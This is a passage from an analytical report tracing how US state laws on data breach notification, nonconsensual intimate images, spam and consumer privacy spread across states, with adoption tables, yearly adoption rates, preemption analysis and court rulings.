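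For the later years, the main sources are the effective dates in Perkins Coie's *Security Breach Notification Chart* (2008) and the state table in Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* Both sets of dates need converting to signing dates. For example, Alaska's law took effect in 2009 and Mississippi's in 2011, but their governors signed them a year earlier. The resulting total for 2009 matches the 45 that Romanosky and colleagues report.

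| Year | New states | Total | Share of remaining states that adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1 (California) | 1 | |
| 2003–04 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 2005 | 22 | 23 | 45% |
| 2006 | 11 | 34 | 41% |
| 2007 | 5 | 39 | 31% |
| 2008 | 5 | 44 | 45% |
| 2009 | 1 (Missouri) | 45 | 17% |
| 2010 | 1 (Mississippi) | 46 | 20% |
| 2011–18 | 4 (Kentucky in 2014, New Mexico in 2017, South Dakota and Alabama in 2018) | 50 | 15% a year |

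Data breach notification laws reached ten states in the third year of the wave, 25 in the fourth and 45 in the seventh. Adoption took off in 2005, and from then the laws reached ten states within months, 25 in about a year and 45 in four years. The last five states took nine more years.

Indiana's 2005 law and Oklahoma's 2006 law covered only state agencies. Counting each state only from when it extended the duty to businesses lowers the total by one in some years, but doesn't change the years in which the 10th, 25th and 45th states adopted laws. Vaaler and Greenwood date Texas's law to 2009, Connecticut's and Vermont's to 2012 and Florida's to 2014. All four states had laws by the end of 2006, so these appear to be the dates of later rewrites. Using their dates would still put the 10th state in 2005 and the 25th in 2006, but would put the 45th in 2012.

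Adoptions did not follow the S-shaped curve that contagion produces. Gray's formula pairs each state that has a law with each state that doesn't. California and the 49 other states made 49 pairs in 2005, so 22 adoptions would mean that 45 percent of pairs yielded a law. At that rate, the 23 states with laws and the 27 without would have produced 279 new laws in 2006. Instead, a remaining state was slightly less likely to adopt in 2006 than in 2005, though it had 23 examples to follow rather than one. The outside-pressure term in Boushey's formula fits this pattern much better, because California supplied the text of the laws but a scandal determined when other states adopted them.

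From 2003 to 2018, a state without a data breach notification law had about a 20 percent chance of adopting one in a given year, four times the average that DellaVigna and Kim found for recent state laws. All 50 states eventually adopted one, so the figure doesn't leave out any states that never did.

The legislative calendar also sped up adoption. The four legislatures that now meet only in odd years (Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas) all passed their laws in 2005. If the news had broken in the spring of 2006, they would probably have waited until 2007.

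### What other states copied, and what they changed

Most states kept California's framework. Their laws apply to a breach that "compromises the security, confidentiality, or integrity" of personal information, cover the same core list of data, exempt encrypted files and allow notice through the media. Hayes (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Data Breach Laws*, found that the statutes look much alike but that their small differences are substantial when taken together.

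Arkansas, Connecticut and Florida kept California's cutoffs for media notice, $250,000 or 500,000 people, but other states lowered them. Colorado kept the dollar figure and halved the number of people. Arizona and West Virginia chose $50,000 or 100,000 people. Wyoming, with just over half a million residents, chose $10,000 or 10,000 people for companies based there.

Other changes mattered more:

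| Provision | California's original | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Name plus Social Security, license or account number | Arkansas added medical information (2005); Wisconsin added DNA and biometric data (2006) |
| Harm threshold | None | Arkansas excused notice if harm was not reasonably likely; Arizona required likely "substantial economic loss" |
| Deadline | No fixed number of days | 45 days in Florida (2005) and Wisconsin (2006) |
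| Notice to the attorney general | None | Colorado and Arizona added it in 2018 for larger breaches |
| Private lawsuits | Allowed | Delaware and Florida left enforcement to the state |

The harm threshold was the provision businesses had most reason to fight for, because it lets them skip notification for breaches they judge harmless. By Vaaler and Greenwood's coding, 30 states have some version of it: 11 of the 22 that acted in 2005 and 19 of the 27 that acted later. Their table reflects later amendments, so this is only rough evidence, but it suggests that firms won better terms as the wave went on. Some states also exempted companies that already followed federal privacy rules, which California had not done.

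These states adopted the law before anyone had shown that it worked. In 2005, legislators could see only that California's law had brought a breach to light. Romanosky and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to measure the law's effect, and their data run to 2009, when 45 states already had one. They found that the laws cut reported identity theft by about 6 percent. Vaaler and Greenwood also found a drop in the early years, but none over the whole period from 2005 to 2019, and no reduction in breaches. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared provisions and concluded that requiring notice to state regulators lowers identity theft reports by about 10 percent, while forcing firms to disclose low-risk breaches raises them by about 5 percent. If that is right, the harm threshold was a sensible addition as well as a concession.

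States kept amending their laws after adopting them. California added medical and health insurance data to its law in October 2007, according to Proskauer's *Updated Breach Notification Laws* (2007). Other states were still amending theirs in 2018, when South Dakota and Alabama became the last two to adopt one. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, describes a new 30-day deadline in Colorado, wider definitions of personal data in several states, and a Connecticut requirement that firms pay for two years of identity theft protection. The South Dakota and Alabama laws had from the start features that other states had added over the years, such as explicit deadlines and notice to regulators.

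State laws still differed after every state had adopted one. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2018) counted only eight states whose laws covered paper records as of 2018. States also kept changing their laws after that. Illinois, for example, added provisions in 2020. A forecaster who tracks only first adoptions would miss these differences and changes, including the provision that Kesari found most effective.

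### The last five states

At the end of 2009, Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi, New Mexico and South Dakota still had no law. New Mexico usually votes Democratic for president and the other four vote Republican, so they weren't a party bloc. From 2010 on, each remaining state had about a 16 percent chance of acting in a given year. At that rate, the last of five states would act after about 14 years on average, so the nine years they took is not especially long and doesn't need a special cause in each state. The drop in the yearly chance, from above 40 percent during the rush, does need explaining.

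The most likely reason is that going without a law harmed residents less each year. A national company that suffered a breach already had to notify customers in 45 states, and after ChoicePoint it would have looked bad to leave out the other five. Legislatures in those five states had little to gain from passing a law, and inaction caused no obvious scandal. This is an inference from how the laws work, and it would be weakest for breaches at purely local organizations, whose victims had no other state's law to help them.

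Bills could also fail in committee. According to the Alaska legislature's file on *Senate Bill 222* (2006), the consumer privacy bill got hearings in the Senate Finance Committee but never left it. The file includes a table of other states' laws compiled by an industry group, the National Card Coalition. Alaska passed a law two years later.

A breach at the credit bureau Equifax may have helped persuade the last two states to pass notification laws. Equifax disclosed the breach, which affected about 147 million people, in September 2017, and South Dakota and Alabama passed their laws the following spring. But New Mexico had passed its law before the disclosure, and two states are too few to show whether the breach influenced them.

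### Why Congress never replaced the state laws

Congress had displaced most state spam laws in 2003, and businesses hoped it would do the same to state breach notification laws. Proskauer reported that companies' lobbyists backed a federal bill in 2005 that would have preempted the state laws, because their clients wanted one national standard. Vaaler and Greenwood note that consumer groups also favored a national law. Stevens listed 18 data security bills in the Congress of 2005 and 2006. Senate committees approved three, but none became a general breach law. A later Senate report on another such bill described a single national law as long overdue, but none passed.

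Consumer advocates and companies wanted different national laws. The Senate's *S. 1326* (2005) would have required notice only when a breach posed a "significant risk of identity theft", a looser duty than California's. Consumer advocates saw a weak federal law that overrode state laws as a step backward, while companies saw that a strong one would still leave them with differing state rules if it let states go further. Each new state law made agreement harder, because more residents stood to lose protection and more attorneys general stood to lose cases they could otherwise bring.

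Companies could also manage without a deal by notifying everyone under the strictest rules that applied. The cost was annoying but rarely ruinous. Congress took some of the pressure off by passing laws for particular kinds of data, such as veterans' records in 2006 and health records in 2009. This explanation is untested, but it fits the outcome, a national practice made up of 50 state laws. Dempsey, in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*, describes the result as in effect a nationwide rule with variations.

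### What this wave predicts

By the end of 2004, California's law had been on the books for two years and no other state had copied it. If every other state had had the usual 5 percent chance of adopting it each year, the chance of two years without an adoption would have been less than 1 in 100. A forecaster who concluded that other states didn't want the law would have been making a natural but serious mistake. An inexpensive, popular law can go unadopted until a scandal, and the early count of adoptions doesn't help predict when the scandal will come.

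By July 2005 the forecast should have been very different. At least 17 states had breach notification laws, including states as dissimilar as Texas and Connecticut, and the sponsors came from both parties. This wave suggests that a new law with little ideological conflict and costs that fall on firms will pass in half the states within about a year of when adoption speeds up, in 45 within four or five years, and eventually in all or nearly all 50. The last few states may take another decade. Firms will probably get exceptions written into the laws, with more of them in states that act later. Once about twenty states have acted, a federal law is unlikely to replace the state laws.

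Those numbers would be too optimistic for many other laws because of two features of breach notification. The first state's law applied to companies everywhere, so people in other states could see exactly what protection they lacked. Breach laws also required little of companies until a breach occurred, so companies mostly had reason to negotiate the terms. They have more reason to oppose an entire bill when it would change how they make money every day.

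## Intimate-image laws, 2004 to 2025

Laws against sharing intimate images require much less of companies than breach notification laws do. They punish the person who posts or sends a sexual picture of someone without that person's consent, and Section 230, a 1996 federal law, already shields websites from most liability under state law for what their users post. State intimate-image laws spread slowly at first, although a forecaster might have expected faster adoption because businesses had so little at stake. New Jersey passed one in 2004 and Alaska in 2006, but almost no other state did until California in 2013. By 2019, 46 states had one.

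### Two early laws and a long wait

New Jersey made it a crime to disclose a picture of someone's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent, if the discloser knows he has no right to. *Deconstructing the Statutory Landscape of "Revenge Porn"* (Sales and Magaldi, 2020) compared the criminal statutes of 46 states and put New Jersey's among the four broadest, because a prosecutor need not prove that the discloser wanted to hurt the victim.

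Alaska added a clause to its harassment law that applies only to people who mean to harass or annoy and carries a maximum sentence of 90 days in jail. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *State Revenge Porn Laws* (2023), it is unclear whether the clause covers pictures that the victim gave the offender, which is the usual revenge porn case.

Of the other 49 states, only Alaska had passed a law by the end of 2012. If each had had the typical 5 percent chance of adopting in a given year, about 16 would have done so. Some lists add Texas, which had an older law that prosecutors could use, but a court struck down part of it in 2014.

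### The adoption curve

Sales and Magaldi's appendix gives an enactment year for each state, but some of those years are for other statutes or later amendments. It dates Idaho's law to 2004, Maryland's to 2018, Utah's to 2019 and Wisconsin's to 2017, although NCSL's *State 'Revenge Porn' Legislation* listed all four states in September 2014. It gives 2015 for Illinois, where the bill became law in December 2014. It gives 2014 for Texas, but the Texas legislature did not meet that year, so the law dates from 2015.

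West Virginia's year is the hardest to determine. The appendix gives 2000, apparently from a neighboring section of the state's code. The table below uses 2017, an estimate that makes the total consistent with the count of 38 states in July of that year in *"Revenge Porn" Reform* (Franks, 2017).

| Year | New states | Total | Share of remaining states that adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | New Jersey | 1 | |
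| 2005–12 | Alaska (2006) | 2 | 0.3% a year |
| 2013 | California | 3 | 2% |
| 2014 | Arizona, Colorado, Delaware, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Illinois, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Utah, Virginia, Wisconsin | 15 | 26% |
| 2015 | Arkansas, Connecticut, Florida, Louisiana, Maine, Nevada, New Mexico, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oregon, Texas, Vermont | 27 | 34% |
| 2016 | Kansas, Michigan, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Tennessee, Washington | 35 | 35% |
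| 2017 | Alabama, Iowa, West Virginia | 38 | 20% |
| 2018 | Kentucky, Missouri, Ohio, Rhode Island | 42 | 33% |
| 2019 | Indiana, Montana, Nebraska, New York | 46 | 50% |
| 2020–21 | Mississippi, Wyoming (both 2021) | 48 | 25% a year |
| 2022–25 | Massachusetts (2024), South Carolina (2025) | 50 | 29% a year |

South Carolina became the last state to enact an intimate-image law in May 2025, according to the victims' law firm C.A. Goldberg. Ballotpedia's *Nonconsensual pornography (revenge porn) laws in the United States* lists laws in all 50 states as of that June.

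Some individual dates could still be off by a year, but the 10th, 25th and 45th adoptions fall in the same years as in the table even with Sales and Magaldi's uncorrected dates. The first adoption, though, would be West Virginia's, in 2000. That one doubtful date would add four years to the length of the wave, which is a good reason not to measure only from the first law.

Take-off came in 2014, when twelve states acted after a decade in which three had. The choice of starting point changes the picture completely:

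| Milestone | Year reached | Years from first law (2004) | Years from take-off (2014) | Breach notification laws, years from take-off (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 states | 2014 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 states | 2015 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 45 states | 2019 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| 50 states | 2025 | 21 | 11 | 13 |

Intimate-image laws spread far more slowly than breach notification laws when counted from the first law, but at nearly the same pace when counted from take-off. Breach notification took three years from the first law to reach ten states and seven to reach 45. From the first law onward, a state without an intimate-image law had about an 8 percent chance of adopting one each year, against 20 percent for breach notification. From take-off onward, the figures are 30 and 35 percent. A forecaster in 2012 could not have guessed from New Jersey's example when adoption would take off, but one in early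 2015 could have used the breach notification curve to predict the spread to within about a year, until the last few states.

As with breach notification, the rush seems to reflect outside pressure rather than states copying one another. Gray's formula counts pairs of one state with a law and one without. At the start of 2014, three states had a law and 47 did not, which makes 141 pairs. Twelve states adopted laws that year, one for every twelve pairs. At the start of 2016 there were 621 pairs, but only eight states adopted laws that year, one for every 78 pairs. About a third of the remaining states adopted a law in 2015, when 15 states already had one, and the share was no higher in 2018, when 38 did. It rose to half in 2019, but only eight states were left by then. The likely sources of the outside pressure are known.

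### The campaign behind the rush

In 2012 a Miami woman now known as Holly Jacobs found that pictures she had meant only for her partner were spreading across websites and reaching her employer and friends. Police and lawyers told her it wasn't a crime. After finding a law review article on online harassment by Mary Anne Franks, a Miami professor, she asked Franks to help her change the law. That conversation led to the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), as Franks recalls in UVA Law's *History of CCRI*.

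Franks had never drafted a bill when she put a model statute on a legal blog in 2013. Commenters accused her of wanting to destroy free speech, and she revised it in light of the objections. The version in Franks (2021), *Drafting an Effective "Revenge Porn" Law*, a guide for legislators, makes it a crime to knowingly disclose, or threaten to disclose, an image of an identifiable person who is nude or engaged in a sexual act. The offender must know that the person has not consented, or recklessly ignore that risk, but the motive is irrelevant. The model exempts images of people who chose to expose themselves in public or commercial settings, and disclosures in the public interest, such as reporting a crime. A further requirement, that the victim had a reasonable expectation of privacy, is in brackets because Franks thinks the phrase may create more confusion than it removes.

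CCRI advised drafters in most of the states that passed laws. Iowa shows how its influence could spread. In September 2016 Franks told an audience at Drake University that Iowa had no law against revenge porn. A second-year law student, Erin Romar, then helped draft a bill with the school's legislative center, and the legislature passed it on April 19, 2017, according to Drake Law School's *Drake 2L's work leads to new Iowa revenge porn law being passed* (2017). The local broadcaster KNIA KRLS instead credits a detective in the town of Pella, who noticed the gap, and a county attorney, who took it to the bill's sponsor, Representative Greg Heartsill. Legislators may well have heard from both groups. Either way, a local person with a grievance could now find a ready-made text and an expert to explain it, which nobody could in 2006.

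The harm had also become easier to see. Sales and Magaldi describe IsAnyoneUp.com, whose owner, Hunter Moore, published pictures sent in by angry ex-partners and paid a hacker to steal more. Moore claimed the site had 30 million page views a month, and he talked about it on television. After he gave up the site in 2012, imitators appeared, and some listed victims' names and where they lived.

Celebrity photo leaks cannot have started the rush of state laws, though people often credit them with getting the laws passed. The largest leak, of private pictures of Jennifer Lawrence and many other actresses, came on August 31, 2014. By September 12, NCSL's list already had thirteen states that had legislated since 2013, and nearly all their legislatures had adjourned for the year before the leak. The leak may have helped the 2015 bills pass, though the legislative calendar also helped. Nevada, North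 Dakota and Texas, which hold no regular sessions in even years, all passed laws in 2015. Montana, the other state on that schedule, did not pass one until 2019, in its third regular session after take-off.

### Which states moved first

Party control had little to do with when states adopted these laws. Of the twelve states that acted in 2014, Republicans fully controlled the governments of six (Arizona, Georgia, Idaho, Pennsylvania, Utah and Wisconsin) and Democrats five (Colorado, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois and Maryland), while Virginia's was divided. The last two states to act were Democratic-leaning Massachusetts and Republican-leaning South Carolina.

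Geography offers only weak evidence that the laws spread between neighbors. Ten of those twelve states border another of the twelve, with one cluster around Utah and another around Maryland, but twelve states picked at random would include about eight with a neighbor in the group. Most of the twelve also passed their laws within a few months of each other, too soon for one legislature to see how a neighbor's law had worked.

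There is little formal research on the question. *An Explanation of the Enactment of Nonconsensual Pornography Policies within States*, a thesis written when 27 states had laws, sets out to test four explanations for adoption: each state's characteristics, its record of regulating the internet, adoption by its neighbors, and similarities in how states worded the punishment. The last is sensible because legislators in neighboring states with the same unusual penalty have probably read each other's bills. But the date of the thesis limits how far its results could be trusted. Its 27 adopters are barely above the rough minimum that Mallinson and Jansa's work suggests, and the 23 states it would have had to treat as undecided all adopted laws within ten years.

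The delay in the last states to pass a law needs no special explanation either. Between 2014 and 2019, a state without an intimate-image law had about a 31 percent chance of passing one each year. At that rate, the last of the four states still without a law at the end of 2019 would take about six years on average to pass one, and it took six.

Congress did not displace these laws or speed their adoption. A federal criminal bill based on Franks's model, introduced in 2016 with the support of Facebook and Twitter, did not pass. In 2022, when 48 states already had criminal laws, Congress gave victims a right to sue in federal court. It created a federal crime with the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025, the same month that South Carolina enacted its law.

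### What the laws prohibit

CCRI had more influence over when states legislated than over what they wrote. Most states rejected the main point of its model law, that the offender's motive doesn't matter. Foley (2021), in *But, I Didn't Mean to Hurt You*, counted 50 statutes from 48 states, the District of Columbia and Guam, and found that 36 require some intent to harm the victim. Foley calls these laws harassment-based and the others privacy-based.

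Whether a law requires intent to harm decides many cases. Someone who shows friends a partner's nude photograph to brag violates the partner's privacy but may not intend harm. In a 2017 CCRI survey of 3,044 adults, 79 percent of those who admitted sharing such images said they were just sharing them with friends, and 12 percent gave a revenge motive. Sales and Magaldi conclude that a law requiring intent to harm misses the other 88 percent of offenders. That figure is too precise, because it relies on what offenders were willing to say about their motives. But even if the true share with a malicious motive were three times as high, such a law would still miss most offenders.

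Sales and Magaldi found seven elements that a statute might require a prosecutor to prove, including actual emotional distress and an identifiable victim. Thirteen laws required at least five of them. Four states (Indiana, Iowa, New Jersey and Wisconsin) had what they call comprehensive laws, which depend only on consent. Iowa probably doesn't belong in that group, because the Iowa General Assembly's *House File 526* put the new offense inside the state's harassment statute, which begins by requiring an intent to "intimidate, annoy, or alarm another person".

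Penalties varied as much. In Sales and Magaldi's tables, a first offense is a felony in about eleven of the 46 states, and the maximum sentence is seven years in Missouri and 90 days in Alaska. New York, Pennsylvania and Washington also let victims sue. Other states added that right later, including Iowa, where *House File 233* (2021) adopted a uniform act on the subject. A criminal conviction does not by itself take a picture off the internet. According to EPIC's table, courts can order a picture's removal in Colorado but not in Alabama, Arizona or California.

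States kept amending these laws, mostly to broaden them. California's 2013 statute did not cover pictures that victims had taken of themselves, a large share of the images at issue, until the legislature added them the next year. Oregon's law covered only images posted on a website until a 2019 amendment. Alabama and Arkansas both initially required intent to harass. In the current texts that C.A. Goldberg reproduces, the basic offense no longer requires it, though in Arkansas intent to harm makes the crime a felony. Arkansas has also stopped limiting the offense to relatives, household members and partners. Many states have since extended their laws to images made with AI.

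State intimate-image laws often changed substantially within five years of adoption. Legislators seem to have passed narrow versions first and widened them once prosecutors ran into the limits of those versions.

### The First Amendment challenges

The first laws were narrow partly for fear that courts would strike them down. The First Amendment protects sexual images unless they are obscene, and most private nude pictures are not. Critics told Franks in 2013 that no criminal law against sharing them could survive a court challenge. Requiring intent to harm seemed to make a law safer, because the crime then resembled harassment, which states already punished.

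State supreme courts began ruling on these laws in 2019, when more than 40 states had already passed them. That year, Vermont's supreme court upheld its state's law. The court treated the law as a restriction based on what an image shows, so it applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires the government to have a compelling reason for a law and to use the least restrictive means of achieving its aim. Laws that limit speech rarely pass this test, but Vermont's did because the court accepted that exposure gravely harms victims and that the law covered little beyond such exposure.

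The Illinois case, *People v. Austin*, was a better test of the model statute, since Illinois had based its law on CCRI's text and required no intent to harm. A trial judge struck the law down, partly because it lacked that requirement, and the state appealed. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed in October 2019. It reasoned that the law regulates how someone obtains and shares an image rather than what the image shows, since sharing the same picture with consent is legal. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test that asks whether a law serves a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The judges held that the offender's motive makes no difference to the victim's injury. They also doubted that privacy or copyright lawsuits could replace the law, because such lawsuits neither deter the conduct nor reliably get the images removed. The US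 Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2020.

Minnesota, Texas and Indiana followed. By April 2022 the highest courts of all five states had upheld their laws, four of them under strict scrutiny, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022). The Texas ruling does not bind the state's lower courts. The report for Congress picks out three features that helped in the strict scrutiny cases:

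- The offender had to be at fault about consent. The standard ran from negligence in Indiana and Minnesota, through recklessness in Texas, to actual knowledge in Vermont.
- Several laws exempted disclosures to the police or on matters of public concern.
- Several applied only where the victim could reasonably expect privacy.

Intent to harm is missing from that list, and the Illinois, Indiana and Minnesota laws did not require it. Foley argues on similar grounds that states never needed to. Legislators in 2014 and 2015 could not have known that, but those who kept the requirement after 2020 had less excuse. The rulings came from five state courts, and the US Supreme Court has never decided whether such images deserve full First Amendment protection. The winning arguments also depend on the picture being private and real, so they do not automatically apply to a fabricated one.

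### Iowa, the 35th state

Arkfeld (2026), in *How Iowa's "Revenge Porn" and AI-Generated Porn Laws Disproportionately Harm Women*, writes that Iowa became the 35th state to criminalize this conduct when it passed House File 526 in March 2024. Arkfeld also writes that 48 states ban it. The two counts presumably use different definitions, one stricter than the other.

Arkfeld's source for the 35 is a newspaper story from March 27, 2017. House File 526 amends the Iowa Code of 2017, and KNIA KRLS reported that it was among the last bills Governor Terry Branstad would sign before he left office that May. The history note in *Iowa Code 2026, Section 708.7* (2026) also lists a 2017 act, and an Iowa court convicted a man under the 2019 version of the section, according to FindLaw's *State of Iowa v. Kadin Jeffrey Miller*. When the bill passed, Drake Law School counted Iowa as the 35th state. The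 table above has 35 states before Iowa rather than 34, probably because one of the lists is missing a state.

Iowa's *H.F. 2240*, signed on April 19, 2024, extended the offense to images altered to depict a real person and required adult offenders to register as sex offenders. A tracker could fairly date Iowa's law to 2017 if it counts the crime, 2021 if it counts the right to sue, or 2024 if it counts altered images, but no definition makes Iowa the 35th state in 2024.

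Sources also define these laws differently, and those differences are larger than the confusion over Iowa. NCSL counted New York in 2014 because of an earlier law, while Sales and Magaldi date its criminal statute to 2019. Fallik, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Revenge Porn*, searched the criminal codes of all 50 states as they stood between the 2016 and 2017 sessions, using terms such as "voyeurism", "obscene" and "harassment" as well as "intimate" and "image". They found relevant statutes in 49 states, all but Wyoming, where the law covered only minors. The CCRI list they compared this with had 41 states. It must date from after July 2017, when Franks's count was still 38.

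The broad search picks up laws on hidden cameras and obscenity that don't cover a picture the victim willingly sent to a partner. The wave was almost over at the end of 2016 by the broad definition, but by the narrower one 15 states still had no law, and the last of them passed one more than eight years later.

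## Spam, consumer privacy and age-verification laws: waves that stopped or split

Breach notification and intimate-image laws reached all 50 states, but three other waves did not. A forecaster who looked only at the first two would expect any new law to reach every state. Spam laws had reached 36 states when Congress overrode most of their provisions. Consumer privacy laws have reached 24 states in eight years. Laws that require pornographic websites to check visitors' ages have reached 27 states, none of which was under full Democratic control when it acted.

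### Spam laws, 1997 to 2003

The Nevada Legislature passed the first state spam law, *Senate Bill No. 13*, which the governor approved on July 8, 1997. It let recipients sue over unsolicited advertising e-mail unless the sender had labeled it and explained how to stop it. California was only the third state to act, in September 1998, according to the law firm Thelen Reid's newsletter *California Enacts Two “Anti-Spam” Bills Targeting Unsolicited Email*.

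States then began passing spam laws faster. Smith (2001), in *Junk E-mail*, a briefing for Congress, listed 15 states with spam laws as of March 2000. Later editions (Smith, 2002; Smith, 2003) took their lists from a website run by David Sorkin, a law professor.

| Date | States with a spam law |
|---|---|
| July 1997 | 1 |
| September 1998 | 3 |
| March 2000 | 15 |
| October 2002 | 25 |
| July 2003 | 35 |
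| January 2004 | 36 |

The last figure comes from Ford's *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), which adds Florida and Oregon to the 35 and leaves out Utah, presumably because Utah had repealed its law. If repealed laws count as adoptions, the total is 37.

From 1998 through 2003, a state without a spam law had roughly a 16 percent chance each year of passing one, not far below the 20 percent for breach notification. Adoption was also speeding up, and nothing in the count suggested that it was about to stop. Ten of the 25 states still without a law passed one in the nine months before July 2003, a rate that breach notification matched only in its fastest years.

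The laws failed, but that was not why states stopped passing them. Smith cites a filtering company's figures showing that spam rose from 8 percent of all e-mail in January 2001 to 45 percent in January 2003. Senders forged their addresses, worked from abroad or ignored the rules. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *State laws fail to suppress spam* (2003), Ray Everett-Church, a lawyer for an anti-spam coalition, said that each new legislature copied the same approach, "thinking maybe lightning will strike".

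Marketers had hoped to avoid legislation. The Direct Marketing Association, their main trade group, set up a voluntary opt-out list in January 2000 and argued that it was enough. In October 2002, when 25 states had laws, the association conceded that the list was not enough and announced that it would seek legislation itself. Companies fought stronger proposals in the states. In their 2003 sessions, eight legislatures considered "no-spam" registries modeled on the list that blocks telemarketing calls. Microsoft and the electronics trade group AeA opposed the idea, and none of the eight bills passed.

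California then went much further than a registry. Its 2003 law banned commercial e-mail to people who had not agreed to receive it, with damages of $1,000 per message, and was due to take effect on January 1, 2004. President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, 2003, and it took effect on January 1 as well. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes* gives preemption as the reason the Act won so much industry support.

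### What CAN-SPAM displaced and what it left

The Act requires commercial e-mail to include a working way to opt out and a postal address, and it bans forged routing information and deceptive subject lines. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can enforce it, but ordinary recipients cannot sue. *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (Coyne, 2026) counts 26 state laws that had allowed recipients to sue.

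The preemption clause has two steps. It displaces state laws written specifically to control commercial e-mail messages. It then makes an exception for state rules against falsity or deception in those messages. Ford sorted the state provisions accordingly:

| Provision | States | Effect of CAN-SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on false subject lines, routing information or return addresses | 32 | Survives |
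| Label such as "ADV" in the subject line | 22 | Displaced |
| Required way to opt out | 21 | Displaced by the federal version |
| Required contact details for the sender | 15 | Displaced by a federal address rule |
| Ban on selling software that fakes routing information | 15 | Survives, because it regulates software |
| Ban on breaking an internet provider's spam policy | 9 | Survives |
| Consent required in advance | 2 | Displaced |

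So states could still punish lying but could no longer restrict honest advertising. Ford argued that they also kept their own remedies for lying, including private lawsuits. Federal appeals courts later read the exception narrowly, throwing out private suits over minor or technical inaccuracies in *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics* (2006) and *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009). States kept legislating within those limits. FindLaw's *In Virginia, Ohio and Maryland, Kingpin Spammers Go to the Slammer* describes an Ohio bill on falsified routing information drafted to coexist with the federal Act.

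CAN-SPAM did little about spam either. Seven months after it took effect, a security company found that 1 percent of spam messages complied with it.

Congress replaced state spam laws when more than 35 states had them, although the breach notification wave suggested that it is unlikely to do so once about twenty states have laws. The most likely explanation is that one strict state law could restrict e-mail marketers nationwide, whereas a company that loses data can satisfy every state by notifying everyone. An e-mail address doesn't show which state its owner lives in, so a marketer facing California's consent rule would have had to stop sending unsolicited e-mail to everybody. Marketers therefore needed a federal law within months and would accept some regulation to get one. Members of Congress wanted something to show angry voters. Senator John McCain told *Time* that he would "vote for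 it, take credit for it" and doubted that it would make much difference.

State laws can also shape the federal law that replaces them. Karch and Rosenthal's *Vertical Diffusion and the Shifting Politics of Electronic Commerce* (2021) studied this influence in the long dispute over sales tax on internet purchases. Advocates who were making no progress in Congress used increasingly aggressive state laws to press it to act. State policies affected which options federal lawmakers considered, mostly in the early stages of legislation. CAN-SPAM fits that pattern, because most of its rules had already appeared in state statutes, though Congress chose the weaker ones.

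### Consumer privacy laws, 2018 to 2026

A comprehensive consumer privacy law gives residents rights over the personal data that companies in most industries hold about them, such as the right to see it, delete it or stop its sale. California passed the first in June 2018. A property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had gathered enough signatures to put a similar measure on the ballot, and the legislature rushed its own bill through so that he would withdraw his measure. Companies disliked the bill but preferred it to the ballot measure, since a law passed by voters is much harder to amend.

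No state followed for more than two years. Virginia did in March 2021, with a different kind of law.

| Year | New states | Total | Share of remaining states that adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | California | 1 | |
| 2019–20 | none | 1 | 0% |
| 2021 | Colorado, Virginia | 3 | 4% |
| 2022 | Connecticut, Utah | 5 | 4% |
| 2023 | Delaware, Florida, Indiana, Iowa, Montana, Oregon, Tennessee, Texas | 13 | 18% |
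| 2024 | Kentucky, Maryland, Minnesota, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Rhode Island | 20 | 19% |
| 2025 | none | 20 | 0% |
| 2026 | Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Vermont | 24 | 13% |

Some trackers list one state fewer because they leave out Florida, whose law applies mainly to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue (Codamail, *US State Privacy Laws*, 2026). According to the same page, the four 2026 laws were signed between March 20 (Oklahoma) and June 16 (Vermont).

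The California and Virginia models both let consumers opt out of the sale of their data. They differ mostly in who is covered and who can enforce the law. California's law covers employees' data as well as customers', is enforced by a dedicated state agency that voters created in 2020, and lets people sue over certain data breaches. Under Virginia's law, only the attorney general can bring a case, and the company first gets 30 days to fix the problem. According to AlgeriaTech's *What 20 Active State Laws Actually Means* (2026), the Virginia template covers companies that handle the data of 100,000 consumers, or of 25,000 if half their revenue comes from selling data.

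Virginia's privacy law became the main model for other states. No state has adopted California's law as a whole, and Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) finds that the latest four laws largely follow the "consensus" framework. States have made additions, some of them significant, such as Maryland's outright ban on the sale of sensitive data. But because the version that spread was Virginia's, dating this wave from California's law is somewhat misleading.

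Industry directly influenced the outcome. Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted the bill that Virginia passed. Businesses have most strongly opposed a general right to sue, which would expose them to class actions over everyday practices. Washington State's legislature took up a privacy bill before Virginia's did but failed to pass it in several successive sessions, largely because the two chambers could not agree on the right to sue. Vermont's legislature passed a bill with a limited right to sue in 2024, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, saying it would make the state hostile to business.

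Party control explains much less. When the 24 states adopted the law, Republicans fully controlled twelve, Democrats fully controlled ten, and two had divided governments. One would expect this near-even split for a model that business groups can accept and privacy advocates can present as progress.

A state without a privacy law had about a 7 percent chance of adopting one each year from 2019 to 2026, a little above the average that DellaVigna and Kim found for recent state laws. The wave took five years to reach ten states and has not reached 25 states after eight years. It has had no scandal like ChoicePoint's, and the laws restrict practices that earn the regulated companies money every day.

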